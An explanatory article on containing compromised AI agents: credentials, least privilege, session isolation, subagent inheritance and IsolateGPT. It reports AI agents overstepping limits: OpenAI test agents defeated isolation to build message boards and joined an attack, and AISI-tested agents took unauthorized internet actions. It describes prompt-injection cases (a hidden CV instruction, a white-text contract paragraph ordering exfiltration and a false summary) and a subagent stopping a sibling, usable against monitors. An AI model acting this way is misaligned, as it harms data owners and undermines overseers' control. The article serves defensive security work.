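# Limiting how far one compromised AI agent can reach in a delegation chain

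## What does it mean to limit a compromised agent's blast radius?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through software tools, such as those for reading files, querying databases and sending messages. Many systems now combine several agents, with one splitting a job and handing the parts to the others. An attacker who takes control of one agent can use everything that agent can read, change or set in motion before someone stops it. Security engineers call this the agent's blast radius. Limiting it means building the system so that a compromised agent can do little damage and the operator can work out the extent of that damage in advance.

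### Agents, credentials and delegation

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) describes the agent's loop. The model reads its context, which is all the text in front of it, including instructions, conversation and earlier results. It then proposes an action, a separate execution layer carries it out, and the result joins the context for the next round. The proposed action is a tool call, which names an operation, such as sending an email, and gives the details, such as the recipient and the text. The model decides the order of the calls as it goes, based on a context that often includes text written by strangers.

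An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts and starts or calls other agents, its subagents, to do them. Subagents may delegate again. The resulting delegation chain runs from a user through one or more agents to a tool.

Most tools worth protecting require a credential, such as an API key (a secret string that opens one service) or an OAuth token (which a service issues after a user clicks "Allow" and which lets another program act for that user within a stated scope). Many credentials work for whoever holds them. An article from O'Reilly, whose author is developing a protocol for this problem, notes that OAuth developed around one person approving one program. When agent A passes work to B and B passes part of it to C, C usually either reuses the original token, which gives it far more authority than its part requires, or has no token, so nobody can trace what it did.

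The theft of access tokens from Drift in August 2025 shows how far an attacker can reach with one agent's credentials. Drift, which the sales-software firm Salesloft owns, is an AI chat agent for company websites. It held OAuth tokens for its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where companies keep their customer records. According to the security firm Mandiant's findings, published in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, later entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment, and took the customers' tokens from there. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export Salesforce records in bulk, then searched the exports for passwords and cloud keys that might open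 further systems. Google's threat-intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The attacker in this case stole credentials rather than tricking a language model, so the incident is evidence of how far one trusted integration can reach, not of how easily models are fooled. Some boundaries held. The attacker also had tokens for Drift's email integration, but Larsen and colleagues found that these could open only the accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, not others on the same company's domain. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that one email account was exposed but its Salesforce environment was untouched. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in Salesloft's main application, which ran on separate infrastructure.

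The response was broad, though. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token at once. Salesloft then took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, and Salesforce also disconnected the main Salesloft application as a precaution.

### Four measures of the damage

Blast radius is more useful as four separate measures than as a single number, because a design can do well on one and badly on another.

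The most obvious measure is the set of operations the system would allow the agent, whether or not its task calls for them. In Muruaga's formal version, the operator assigns each resource a weight between 0 and 1 for the harm its misuse would do, and sets a ceiling for the chain. An agent can reach a resource only if the agent's permissions include it and its weight fits within what remains of the ceiling. For example, if the ceiling is 0.5 and the chain has already used 0.3, an agent with permission for both can reach a contract weighted 0.1 but not a customer database weighted 0.4. The measure depends on how accurate the operator's weights are, and because it counts only resources, it leaves out the effects of other agents acting on a bad result.

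That spread to other agents needs its own measure. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a small smart-home service. A planning agent supplied a device schedule with one corrupted entry, an assistant read the schedule, and the assistant's shared memory carried the error into every later conversation. The test raised an alarm 15 seconds after the assistant started serving users. By then, in the median run without containment, the error had reached 15 of 81 tasks and 7 bad commands had gone to a lamp, with 13 more to follow. No agent exceeded its permissions.

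The same paper describes a much larger case, from OpenAI's internal security evaluations in July 2026. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had legitimate shared credentials for a software-package repository, and they used them to build a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, where roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files. About 700 of them later joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

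Access also has a duration, from the moment of compromise until no usable credential or running process remains. The Drift tokens were revoked 12 days after their first known misuse.

Finally, some damage cannot be undone. An operator can restore an overwritten file from a backup, but can't recall a copied customer list or an email that has left the company. Muruaga therefore gives irreversible effects a separate ceiling. A credential that expires after ten minutes is much safer than one that lasts a month, but it still leaves time for irreversible damage, because sending an email takes about a second.

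### Why designers assume that an attack will succeed

Prompt injection is the most common way to compromise an agent. An attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may follow it.

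Database software had a similar flaw, SQL injection, and engineers fixed it by making the database treat user input strictly as data. David C doubts that a comparable fix exists for language models. A model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between an instruction and a document. Training and careful formatting make an attack less likely to work, but they don't create that boundary.

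*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. Every model fell to some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. The researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because contestants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack.

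Those models are now old, and newer ones have improved. The Decoder reports Anthropic's own finding that attacks on its model Opus 5, working as a browser agent, failed in all 129 test scenarios. But PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on long office tasks, found an attack success rate of 10.0% for the same model. Among the 22 models tested, the rate ranged from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for the worst. PromptArmor is a security vendor and benefits from alarming figures, while Anthropic benefits from reassuring ones. The gap between 0% and 10% is probably due more to differences in the tasks and attacks than to those interests, so a model that resists every attack in one test may still be vulnerable in another.

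An attacker can also make up for a low success rate by trying many times. If each hostile document had a 2% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who sent 50 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

Prevention lowers the chance that an attacker takes over an agent, while containment assumes the takeover has happened and limits what follows. Muruaga uses the usual security term for that assumption, "assume breach". Prevention and containment need separate tests. To test containment, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so that the model's resistance to manipulation didn't affect the result. The Drift theft suggests that containment would still matter even if models resisted injection almost perfectly, since the attacker never needed to fool a model.

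### What the attacker controls, and what has to stay out of reach

A containment claim means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. Muruaga's threat model is fairly typical. It assumes the attacker can plant text in what agents read and fully control one member of the chain, whether a subagent, a tool server or even the orchestrator. The attacker can also watch which actions succeed and probe for gaps, and keeps this influence for one session, meaning the context, files, credentials and processes that belong to one task. The attacker cannot forge signatures, take over the systems that manage keys, cross into another session, or tamper with the enforcement point, the software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. Zhan and colleagues also trust the host machine's operating system, and they assume a weaker attacker that doesn't adapt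 to evade their controls.

Some of these assumptions have failed in practice. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the OpenAI case, agents defeated the controls meant to isolate them. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the sandbox held, but agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs because their tools let them do more than their task allowed. Neither case involved an outside attacker. Narrower permissions would have helped with the second kind of failure, but they do much less against the first, because the enforcement fails.

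The threat model also explains why a rule in a prompt cannot serve as a boundary. An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" enters the model's context as text, and so does an attacker's planted sentence saying that permission has already been given. The model weighs both, and the threat model assumes that the attacker controls the outcome.

When the model proposes a call, an enforcement point looks up which agent is calling and what that agent may do, and refuses any call outside those permissions. The wording of the contract or the CV doesn't affect the decision. If the call is allowed, a gateway can then attach a short-lived credential, as Bhushan recommends, so the model never holds the secret. Prompt rules still have some use as prevention, since they may make mistakes rarer.

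### Twenty contracts, one of them hostile

Suppose a company wants to review 20 supplier contracts. An orchestrator starts 20 reader subagents, one per contract, and each writes a short summary of prices, renewal dates and liability terms. The orchestrator combines the summaries into a report, and a mailer subagent sends the report to the head of purchasing. The reader of contract 14 obeys a paragraph, in white type on a white background, that instructs it to collect every supplier's prices, email them to an outside address, and describe the contract as standard.

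In the careless version of this system, all 22 agents share one session and one token that covers the contract folder and the company mailbox and lasts 30 days. The compromised reader requests the other 19 contracts, and the file server returns them because the token is valid. The reader also sends the email, and it can leave further instructions in the shared notes that every other agent reads. Afterwards, the logs record every action under one account, so the operator cannot easily tell which reader was compromised.

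In a more restricted design, each reader has its own session and a credential that covers one contract and one summary and expires after ten minutes. The mailer may send one message to one address and never opens a contract. The same paragraph still compromises the model, but the enforcement point blocks the request for the other contracts and the email.

| Measure | Shared session and token | Separate sessions and narrow credentials |
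|---|---|---|
| Actions the reader may take | Read, change or delete all 20 contracts; email anyone | Read contract 14; write one summary |
| Other agents it can reach | All 21, through the shared notes | The orchestrator, through the summary, and others only through what the orchestrator passes on |
| Duration of access | Up to 30 days | Up to ten minutes |
| Damage nobody can undo | 20 suppliers' prices leave the company | None directly, though someone may sign a bad contract on the strength of a false summary |

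Under a rule called attenuation, a subagent never receives more authority than its parent holds, and should receive only what its part of the task requires. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a document-analysis agent tries to write to a user's mailbox and the system blocks the request before it reaches the mail software. This example is a design argument, not an experiment, and the protection depends on every call passing through the enforcement point.

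David C passes on a rule of thumb for limiting the reader's permissions, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The company would never let supplier 14 browse competing suppliers' prices or send mail from the company's account, so the agent reading supplier 14's contract shouldn't be able to do either. The rule doesn't stop a compromised reader from misdescribing the contract, because supplier 14 was always free to do that itself, but the orchestrator has every reason to trust the reader's summary.

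## What can be borrowed from microservices and zero-trust security?

Most of the restricted design for the 20 contracts is decades old. Computer scientists developed narrow permissions in the 1970s for computers that many people shared. Cloud companies later split large applications into microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network, and had to stop one broken service from taking down the rest. A group of agents looks much like a group of microservices on a diagram.

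Access-control rules carry over to agents almost unchanged, because an enforcement point can apply them without knowing why a caller made a request. Techniques for containing failures carry over less well, because they work best when a failure produces an error and affects one component at a time. A successful prompt injection may produce no error and may affect several components at once.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

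In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles for systems with many users, as a fallback because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws.

Under least privilege, every program and user has only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an error and shortens the investigation afterwards. If only one reader could open contract 14 and its contents leak, the operator knows which reader to investigate.

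Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, which requires a reliable way to identify the caller. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering an earlier approval, because the caller's authority may have changed since. An agent's authority should therefore be checked at each tool call, not only when the task starts.

Two of their lesser-known principles matter just as much here. Fail-safe defaults means refusing any request that no rule permits. If a designer forgets to permit a legitimate request, it fails and someone complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed. Least common mechanism means sharing as little as possible between users, because anything they share may carry information from one to another. Examples of such sharing are the notes in the careless contract system and the package repository behind the OpenAI agents' message board.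 A permission check alone would not have helped with the repository, because the agents were allowed to use it.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege is harder to apply when a program acts for two parties at once. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

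The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to indicate which it was using for a particular write. Hardy found problems with each of the obvious repairs. A list of forbidden file names would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

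Hardy's answer was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

Agents can easily become confused deputies. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handoff. An attacker then asks the second agent to make a private project public, and the token lets it comply. A capability-based system would pass on only the right that the handoff required.

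Capabilities help less when the confusion happens inside one model. Hardy's compiler had one piece of code that wrote statistics and another that wrote debugging output, so a programmer could attach the correct capability to each. A language model has no such division, so a stranger's email may influence what an agent sends as the user. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) relates freedom from these attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence trusted actions. An agent that reads hostile text and holds a valuable capability lacks that integrity, however well the tokens work. It is safer to have one agent read the text and another hold the capability, as the contract system does with its readers and its mailer.

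### Zero trust and the genuine identity of a compromised agent

In many older company networks, anyone who got inside could reach almost everything. Zero-trust security drops the assumption that a request is safe because it comes from inside the network. The US standards agency NIST set out the usual tenets in its Special Publication 800-207 in 2020. Every data source and service counts as a resource to protect, and all communication needs securing, wherever it comes from. Access lasts for one session, meaning a single connection, and access to one resource doesn't give access to another. The organisation decides each request using a policy and current information about the requester and its device. It also keeps monitoring its systems and uses what it learns to improve the policy. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues,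 2026) lists the publication among the guidelines that NIST will apply to agents.

In a delegation chain, this means the file server shouldn't give reader 14 a second contract just because the request comes from the company's own system. But a compromised agent still has a genuine identity. Sotiropoulos describes EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden instructions in an email led Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak data using the victim's permissions. Copilot would have passed an identity check because it was the right assistant working for the right user. Sotiropoulos concludes that zero trust still matters but isn't enough alone, and recommends adding separation of duties, content checks and monitoring.

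Some companies also have less zero-trust security in place to borrow from than they may think. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, points out that organisations don't yet consistently practise just-in-time access, which means granting a permission only when someone needs it.

### Bulkheads, cells and shuffle sharding

A bulkhead is a wall inside a ship's hull that keeps a leak in one compartment. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) applies the idea to cloud services. Engineers divide a service into cells, separate copies that each serve some customers, so a fault in one cell affects only its customers.

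Shuffle sharding is a refinement that requires few extra resources. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains it with eight workers, such as servers or databases. Suppose they serve 280 clients, and one client sends a request that crashes any worker handling it. If every worker can serve every client, the request moves from one worker to the next until all 280 clients lose service. If the workers are split into four fixed pairs with 70 clients each, only the 70 clients (25%) who share the affected pair lose service.

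Shuffle sharding assigns each client a pair of workers. Eight workers form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 possible pairs, with 10 clients on each. A client that crashes workers 1 and 4 fully takes down only the 10 clients with that exact pair, including itself, which is 1/28 of the total, or about 3.6%. Another 12 pairs contain one of the two crashed workers, and their 120 clients can retry on the other worker in their pair. The remaining 150 clients aren't affected.

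| Arrangement | Clients with no working worker | Clients who must retry on their other worker | Clients who used at least one affected worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 280 | 0 | 280 |
| Four fixed pairs | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Shuffled pairs | 10 | 120 | 130 |

AWS's argument is about outages, where the first column matters most. The last column matters more if an attacker takes over the two workers instead of crashing them and can read the data of every client they serve. In that case, shuffled pairs expose 130 clients and fixed pairs expose 70. An operator who mainly fears theft would do better with fixed pairs, or with a fresh worker for each client.

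Larger systems reduce the overlap. AWS's Route 53, which directs internet traffic to the right addresses, assigns each customer domain 4 of 2,048 virtual servers. That gives about 730 billion combinations, and AWS ensures that no two domains share more than two servers. Grafana Labs' *Configure shuffle sharding* describes a smaller system with 50 partitions, or slices of a data stream, and 4 for each customer. Two random customers have a 29% chance of sharing at least one partition, which is usually tolerable for an outage but less so for a leak.

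Retries also work differently with agents. If a server is overloaded, retrying on another one makes sense. But if an orchestrator gives contract 14 to a second reader because the first behaved oddly, the second reader will read the same malicious paragraph.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is software that counts failed calls to a service and, after too many, blocks further calls for a while. Velida, in *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, describes one in a personal project, an assistant that answers questions about health data. By default, it blocks calls once 10% of them fail within 30 seconds. Without it, the assistant might keep querying an overloaded database and resend the whole conversation to the model each time. Velida estimates that 50 such tool calls would cost about $2, compared with about one cent if the breaker stopped the assistant after three. The estimates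 are for an imagined failure in a single-agent system, but they show why retries cost more with agents than with ordinary services.

The circuit breaker would do little about a compromised agent. If a reader agent emails a price list to an outsider, the mail server reports success and the failure count stays at zero. It would be more useful to count the requests that the enforcement point refuses. If a reader agent asks for 19 contracts it isn't allowed to open, the operator has a good reason to stop it, although a careful attacker would avoid making such requests.

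### Where agents differ from services

Engineers can usually list a service's calls in advance and block everything else. A payment service, for example, might need to contact only a bank and a ledger. An agent chooses its calls while it runs, and Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". According to NIST's blog post, even an agent with strict limits may exploit a vulnerability or use forgotten credentials to reach its goal.

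Permissions are easier to set for narrow jobs than for open-ended ones. For an agent that reads contracts, the operator only has to decide what access that task justifies, without predicting what the agent will try. If the task is to find out why a website is slow, nobody knows at the start which logs and servers the agent will need. The operator must either grant too much access at the beginning or widen the permissions along the way, and a compromised agent can ask for wider permissions too.

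A service that expects a date will normally reject a paragraph, whereas an agent may follow instructions in it. The security vendor Adversa AI argues that this makes the boundaries between agents porous, because one agent's bad output becomes the next one's input. Designers can restore some of this protection by making each reader agent fill in a form, with a number for the price, a date for the renewal and a choice from a fixed list for the liability terms. Ordinary software can reject anything else before it reaches the orchestrator. A false price would still get through, but the form leaves almost no room for a planted instruction.

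The assumption that compartments fail independently is probably the weakest one to borrow. Bulkheads work well when it holds, but 20 reader agents running on one model may all be manipulated by the same text. AWS's shuffle-sharding article describes a close equivalent, a "poisonous request" that harms each worker that handles it. Adding more workers of the same kind doesn't make that request less dangerous.

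Suppose the company adds two agents to check each reader's summary against the contract, and a hostile paragraph has a 2% chance of fooling any one of the three. If their failures were independent, the chance of fooling all three would be 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million. If the same words always fooled all three or none, the chance would be 2%, or 2,500 times higher. For agents with different instructions, it would probably be in between. Using different models should help, but the operator can't assume the lower figure without testing the whole group against the same attacks.

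Narrow permissions still limit each agent when all the agents are compromised together. If an attacker gets the paragraph into all 20 contracts, each agent can still open only its own contract, but together they can read all 20. An operator estimating the blast radius should therefore consider what all the agents that might read the same text could do with their combined permissions.

Cloud services have never been as well contained as the comparison with agents sometimes implies. Adversa AI describes errors in traditional software as typically local, but SiliconANGLE's *Well behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) describes a 2025 failure in DynamoDB, an AWS database service, that arose from the timing of two automated systems that were both working correctly. One was running late and overwrote a newer configuration with an old one, just as the other's cleanup deleted the old one. Permission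 checks examine one call at a time, so they would miss a similar failure between agents, just as they missed the bad schedule in Zhan and colleagues' smart-home test.

### What OWASP and NIST recommend

The security nonprofit OWASP published a Top 10 list of security risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The eighth entry, ASI08, covers cascading failures, in which one fault spreads through connected agents. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project, gives the example of a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, after which other agents accept the alert and shut down parts of the company's own network. SC Media reports that OWASP's warning signs include failures that spread quickly or from one customer to another.

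Velida quotes the entry's ten recommended measures, most of which come from the practices above. They include sandboxes with least privilege, short-lived credentials for each run, and a policy engine between an agent's plan and its execution. OWASP also recommends quotas, circuit breakers, human review of risky outputs, and logs that reveal tampering. A less familiar measure is to replay the past week's agent actions in an isolated copy of the live system before giving agents wider permissions.

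These recommendations come without test results. OWASP (2025) developed the list with more than 100 experts and practitioners, and Sotiropoulos says it also draws on real incidents. Incidents can show that a risk exists, but not how much a quota or a circuit breaker would reduce the damage. The public record for cascades also looks thin, since OWASP's launch announcement names real cases of memory poisoning and rogue agents but none of cascading failures. Replays could supply some of the missing measurements, although Velida has not built one because of the cost. A replay of an ordinary week would reveal little about attacks unless the operator added some.

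NIST is at an earlier stage. Booth and colleagues' paper is a draft consisting mostly of questions, including which controls can limit the damage after a prompt injection. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST plans to build examples in its laboratories with commercial products and publish a practical guide. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". NIST has separately proposed sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

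The agency's blog post recommends that each agent have its own identity and short-lived, narrow credentials, and it points to emerging standards for reducing authority at each delegation. It also warns that frequent approval requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking. This advice comes from public comments, discussions with industry and long experience of managing human and software accounts, rather than from experiments with compromised agents.

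The first phase of NIST's project will exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so its guidance wouldn't cover a version of the contract system in which a supplier's own agent answered questions about the contract.

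## What does isolating sessions keep apart?

Giving each contract reader its own session may not fully isolate it, because a session has several layers and many products separate only some of them. For example, two agents may have separate conversations but work in the same folder, or run on separate virtual machines but hold the same token.

### The layers of a session

| Layer | What it contains | Usual way to separate it | What a compromised reader can do if agents share it |
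|---|---|---|---|
| Model context | Instructions, conversation and tool results | A new conversation for each agent | Put planted text in front of the other readers |
| Memory | Notes that the software reloads in later tasks | A separate store for each task or user | Leave instructions for next month's review |
| Files | Documents, code and settings | A separate folder or disk | Open or alter the other 19 contracts |
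| Processes | Running programs | A container or virtual machine | Stop or tamper with another reader |
| Network access | Addresses that programs can contact | A list of permitted addresses for each agent | Send data to an address that only the mailer needs |
| Credentials | Keys and tokens | A narrow credential for each agent | Act with another agent's authority |

Starting a fresh conversation doesn't protect the contract folder. Locking the folder doesn't help much either if the reader holds a token that fetches the same contracts from a file server.

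Designers usually separate files and processes with containers or virtual machines. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a since-patched flaw in the container software runc that let a crafted container reach the host's files. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which leaves an attacker fewer ways out. Cloud companies now run agents in microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly.

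### What current products separate

Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, part of the documentation for its hosted agents, describes agents that are only partly separated. Each subagent has its own conversation history, but all the agents in a session share one sandbox (the closed environment where their code runs), one filesystem and one set of stored credentials. Anthropic says it separates contexts to improve output and speed up completion, and doesn't mention security.

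One example is a contract-review agent that can start many readers in parallel. Its web search and web fetching are turned off, which removes two ways for data to leave. But if the operator puts all 20 contracts in the shared filesystem, a compromised reader with file tools could open the other 19. The operator can give a predefined subagent fewer tools than its parent, but can't do this for an inline agent, which the parent defines as it hands out work and which uses the parent's tools. Inline agents are on by default, so a careful operator would turn them off or start a separate session for each contract.

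AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* says that the AgentCore Runtime service gives each user session a microVM with its own computing power, memory and filesystem. When the session ends, after 15 minutes without activity or eight hours in total, the service destroys the microVM and wipes its memory. The AWS tool that runs code for an agent also gets its own microVM.

This boundary surrounds a user's whole session, though, rather than each agent inside it. If the orchestrator and its 20 readers all run in one session, the microVM doesn't separate them from one another. AWS also leaves it to the customer's software to match sessions to users. If that software attaches one person's request to another person's session, data will leak even though the microVM works as designed. AWS tells customers to keep lasting context in a separate memory service, so planted text that an agent saves there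 would outlast the microVM.

Sessions are also getting longer. In August, InfoQ (2026) described a newer AgentCore option with a fourteen-day limit and shared file systems, and a similar Microsoft service whose virtual machines keep a home directory between uses. In June, InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS's Lambda MicroVMs save their memory and disk when idle and restore both when they resume. This helps someone returning to a coding project, but it would also bring back a malicious file or running program.

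### What a child copies from its parent

A framework, the software that starts and connects agents, also has to set what information a subagent starts with. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) distinguishes three inheritance modes. Under full inheritance, the child receives all of its parent's memory, which in the paper includes the conversation as well as saved notes. Under partial inheritance, it receives a part that the parent selects. In the "agent-agnostic" mode, it receives nothing. This last mode is the safest, but a child with no background may do its job worse.

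They then state three rules that a secure framework should enforce:

- **Memory:** the child's inherited memory must lie within what its mode allows. If the parent's memory is *m* and the selected part is *s*, the child may hold at most *m* under full inheritance, *s* under partial inheritance, and the empty set otherwise.
- **Resources:** the child may use only the tools and services that its role requires.
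- **Termination:** an agent may stop only its own children, except that the main agent may stop any agent.

Cai and colleagues assume that an attacker has already compromised one agent, and ask how far the damage spreads. Their main subject is OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. They found that an OpenClaw subagent could receive its parent's full state, including chat history and tool settings, whatever its task. In the contract system, planted text would spread like this:

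1. The orchestrator opens contract 14 itself, and the hidden paragraph enters its context.
2. The orchestrator starts a subagent to check some dates, and the framework copies the whole context into it.
3. The checker now has the paragraph in its own history, although it never opened the contract.
4. If the checker starts another subagent, the framework copies the paragraph again.

Every descendant that starts after step 1 therefore has the paragraph, as long as each step makes a full copy. Subagents that were already running don't receive it this way. A child that starts from a short, fixed prompt doesn't receive it either, unless the parent includes the paragraph in that prompt. A child that has the text may not obey it, but each new child gives the attacker another chance.

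To test this, the researchers gave the main agent a harmless rule to read a certain file and report its contents whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it start a subagent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. After changing the file, they sent the subagent a message containing "popcorn", and it read the file and reported the new contents. The test shows that the subagent had copied the rule and then read a shared file, which is narrower than Cai and colleagues' conclusion that inheritance is "live". Giving the agents separate files would have made the rule useless in this case, even if they still shared context.

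### Stale copies and stopped siblings

Suppose the checker starts at 10:00 with a full copy of the orchestrator's context. At 10:05, the operator finds the hidden paragraph and deletes it from the orchestrator's context. The paragraph is still in the checker's copy, because nothing connects the two contexts after the checker starts. For the same reason, a new safety instruction that the operator gives the orchestrator at 10:05 won't reach the checker. To remove the paragraph everywhere, the operator has to find every subagent that started while it was in the orchestrator's context.

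Cai and colleagues derive this from their model of how copying works, and their experiment tested a related problem. The main agent checked that a shared file contained the word SAFE and recorded the result as verified. Meanwhile, a subagent changed the file to COMPROMISED. The framework didn't notify either agent of the other's actions, so the result stayed marked as verified after the file had changed. The experiment shows that agents can act on outdated information, but it didn't test whether an infected child carries on after its parent is cleaned.

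The researchers tested the termination rule more directly. The main agent started one subagent to report the price of Bitcoin every 30 minutes and a second to update it every ten seconds. The researchers told the first subagent, in ordinary language, to stop the second. It found the second subagent and stopped it without asking the main agent. An attacker could use the same weakness to stop an agent that watches for attacks.

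In another test, a subagent marked a disguised program as executable, ran it and set it to start whenever the user logged in. The program ran again after a reboot. Ending that subagent's conversation would not have undone the damage, which was in the computer's files and settings.

The attacks also worked with models from five other vendors. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that the framework is at fault, which is plausible, although they don't report success rates for each model. They ran the attacks only on OpenClaw and assessed two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, from their design. Both start subagents from a prompt written for the role, so planted text spreads only if the parent passes it on. Neither supports the long-lived conversational subagents that made the Bitcoin attack possible. Both can still leave a running child with outdated information, and neither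 formally ties tools to roles, though Hermes asks the user to confirm some critical commands. Cai and colleagues attribute these advantages mostly to missing features, so adding those features in a future version could also add the weaknesses.

### The proposed repairs

Cai and colleagues propose three repairs. They explain how each would have stopped the matching attack, but report no implementation of any of them.

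One of the three is a registry that records each subagent's permitted tools and operations when it starts. An enforcement point checks every call against the registry, and nobody can add permissions to an entry later. A parent can't grant permissions it lacks, and a request to stop a sibling goes to their shared parent for approval. This is the most conventional of the three and probably the most dependable. Cai and colleagues worry that checking explicit "kill" commands wouldn't be enough, because the decision to stop the sibling came from the model's reasoning. But a model can only stop a program through some tool, and Cai and colleagues had turned on command-line access for their tests, so the enforcement point would need to cover the command line as well as the framework's own commands.

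The framework would limit inheritance by dividing the parent's memory into labelled segments, such as public, task-local and privileged, and copying only the segments that the child's role permits. The paper leaves the accuracy of the labels to future work. A deeper problem is that the labels describe how secret a segment is, not whether anyone should trust it. A hostile web page is public, so every child could inherit it. The framework would need another label for where the text came from.

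Cai and colleagues propose a log for stale copies that the parent and all its children can see. The parent records that it has withdrawn a segment, and each child checks the log before acting on anything from that segment. If the model does the checking, a compromised child can skip it, so they suggest a stronger version in which the framework itself rejects actions based on outdated files. Even that version helps only after someone has noticed the planted text. It could also miss conclusions the child has already drawn from the text and written down elsewhere. Stopping the child and starting a new one from a clean context would be simpler, but would lose the child's unfinished work.

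### IsolateGPT and what followed

An earlier design, *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), starts by fully separating apps and then adds narrow channels between them. It is for chatbots that run third-party apps, such as one for email and one for cloud storage. These apps normally share a single model context, so one app's instructions can change how the model uses another.

IsolateGPT gives each app its own process, model instance and memory, in a unit called a spoke. A central hub receives the user's request, plans which apps it needs, and starts the right spoke with the necessary data. If the email app needs a file from the storage app, it has to ask the hub. The hub replies with the required format for the request, asks the user for permission, and passes the request on. Ordinary code handles these messages, so planted text can't make it break the rules. The hub also compares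 each request with the plan it made before any app ran, and warns the user if the request wasn't in the plan.

In one test, a ride-sharing app told the model to add $10 to a competitor's fares. This worked when the apps shared a context but failed in IsolateGPT. In a larger test of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against a version without isolation. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, each with a warning. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the attacks behind the 7.6% would succeed only if the user clicked "allow". NIST's concern about people approving requests without thinking applies here. Wu and colleagues don't try to protect an app from attacks on itself. A malicious email can still take over the email app, but the attack can't reach the stored files without going through the hub.

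Isolation didn't reduce accuracy on the benchmark tasks that used apps, but it took longer:

| Type of request | Without isolation | IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds | 10% |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds | 22% |
| Several apps that exchange data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds | 99% |
| Several apps, up to 13 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds | 116% |

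IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer on about three-quarters of the requests. In a sample of a tenth of the requests, it cost 1.85 times as much. The times in seconds are out of date because the tests used GPT-4, but the relative increases are more informative because they come mainly from the extra planning that each spoke does. Wu and colleagues started every spoke from scratch. A system that kept spokes running would be faster, but it would also keep whatever an attacker had left in them.

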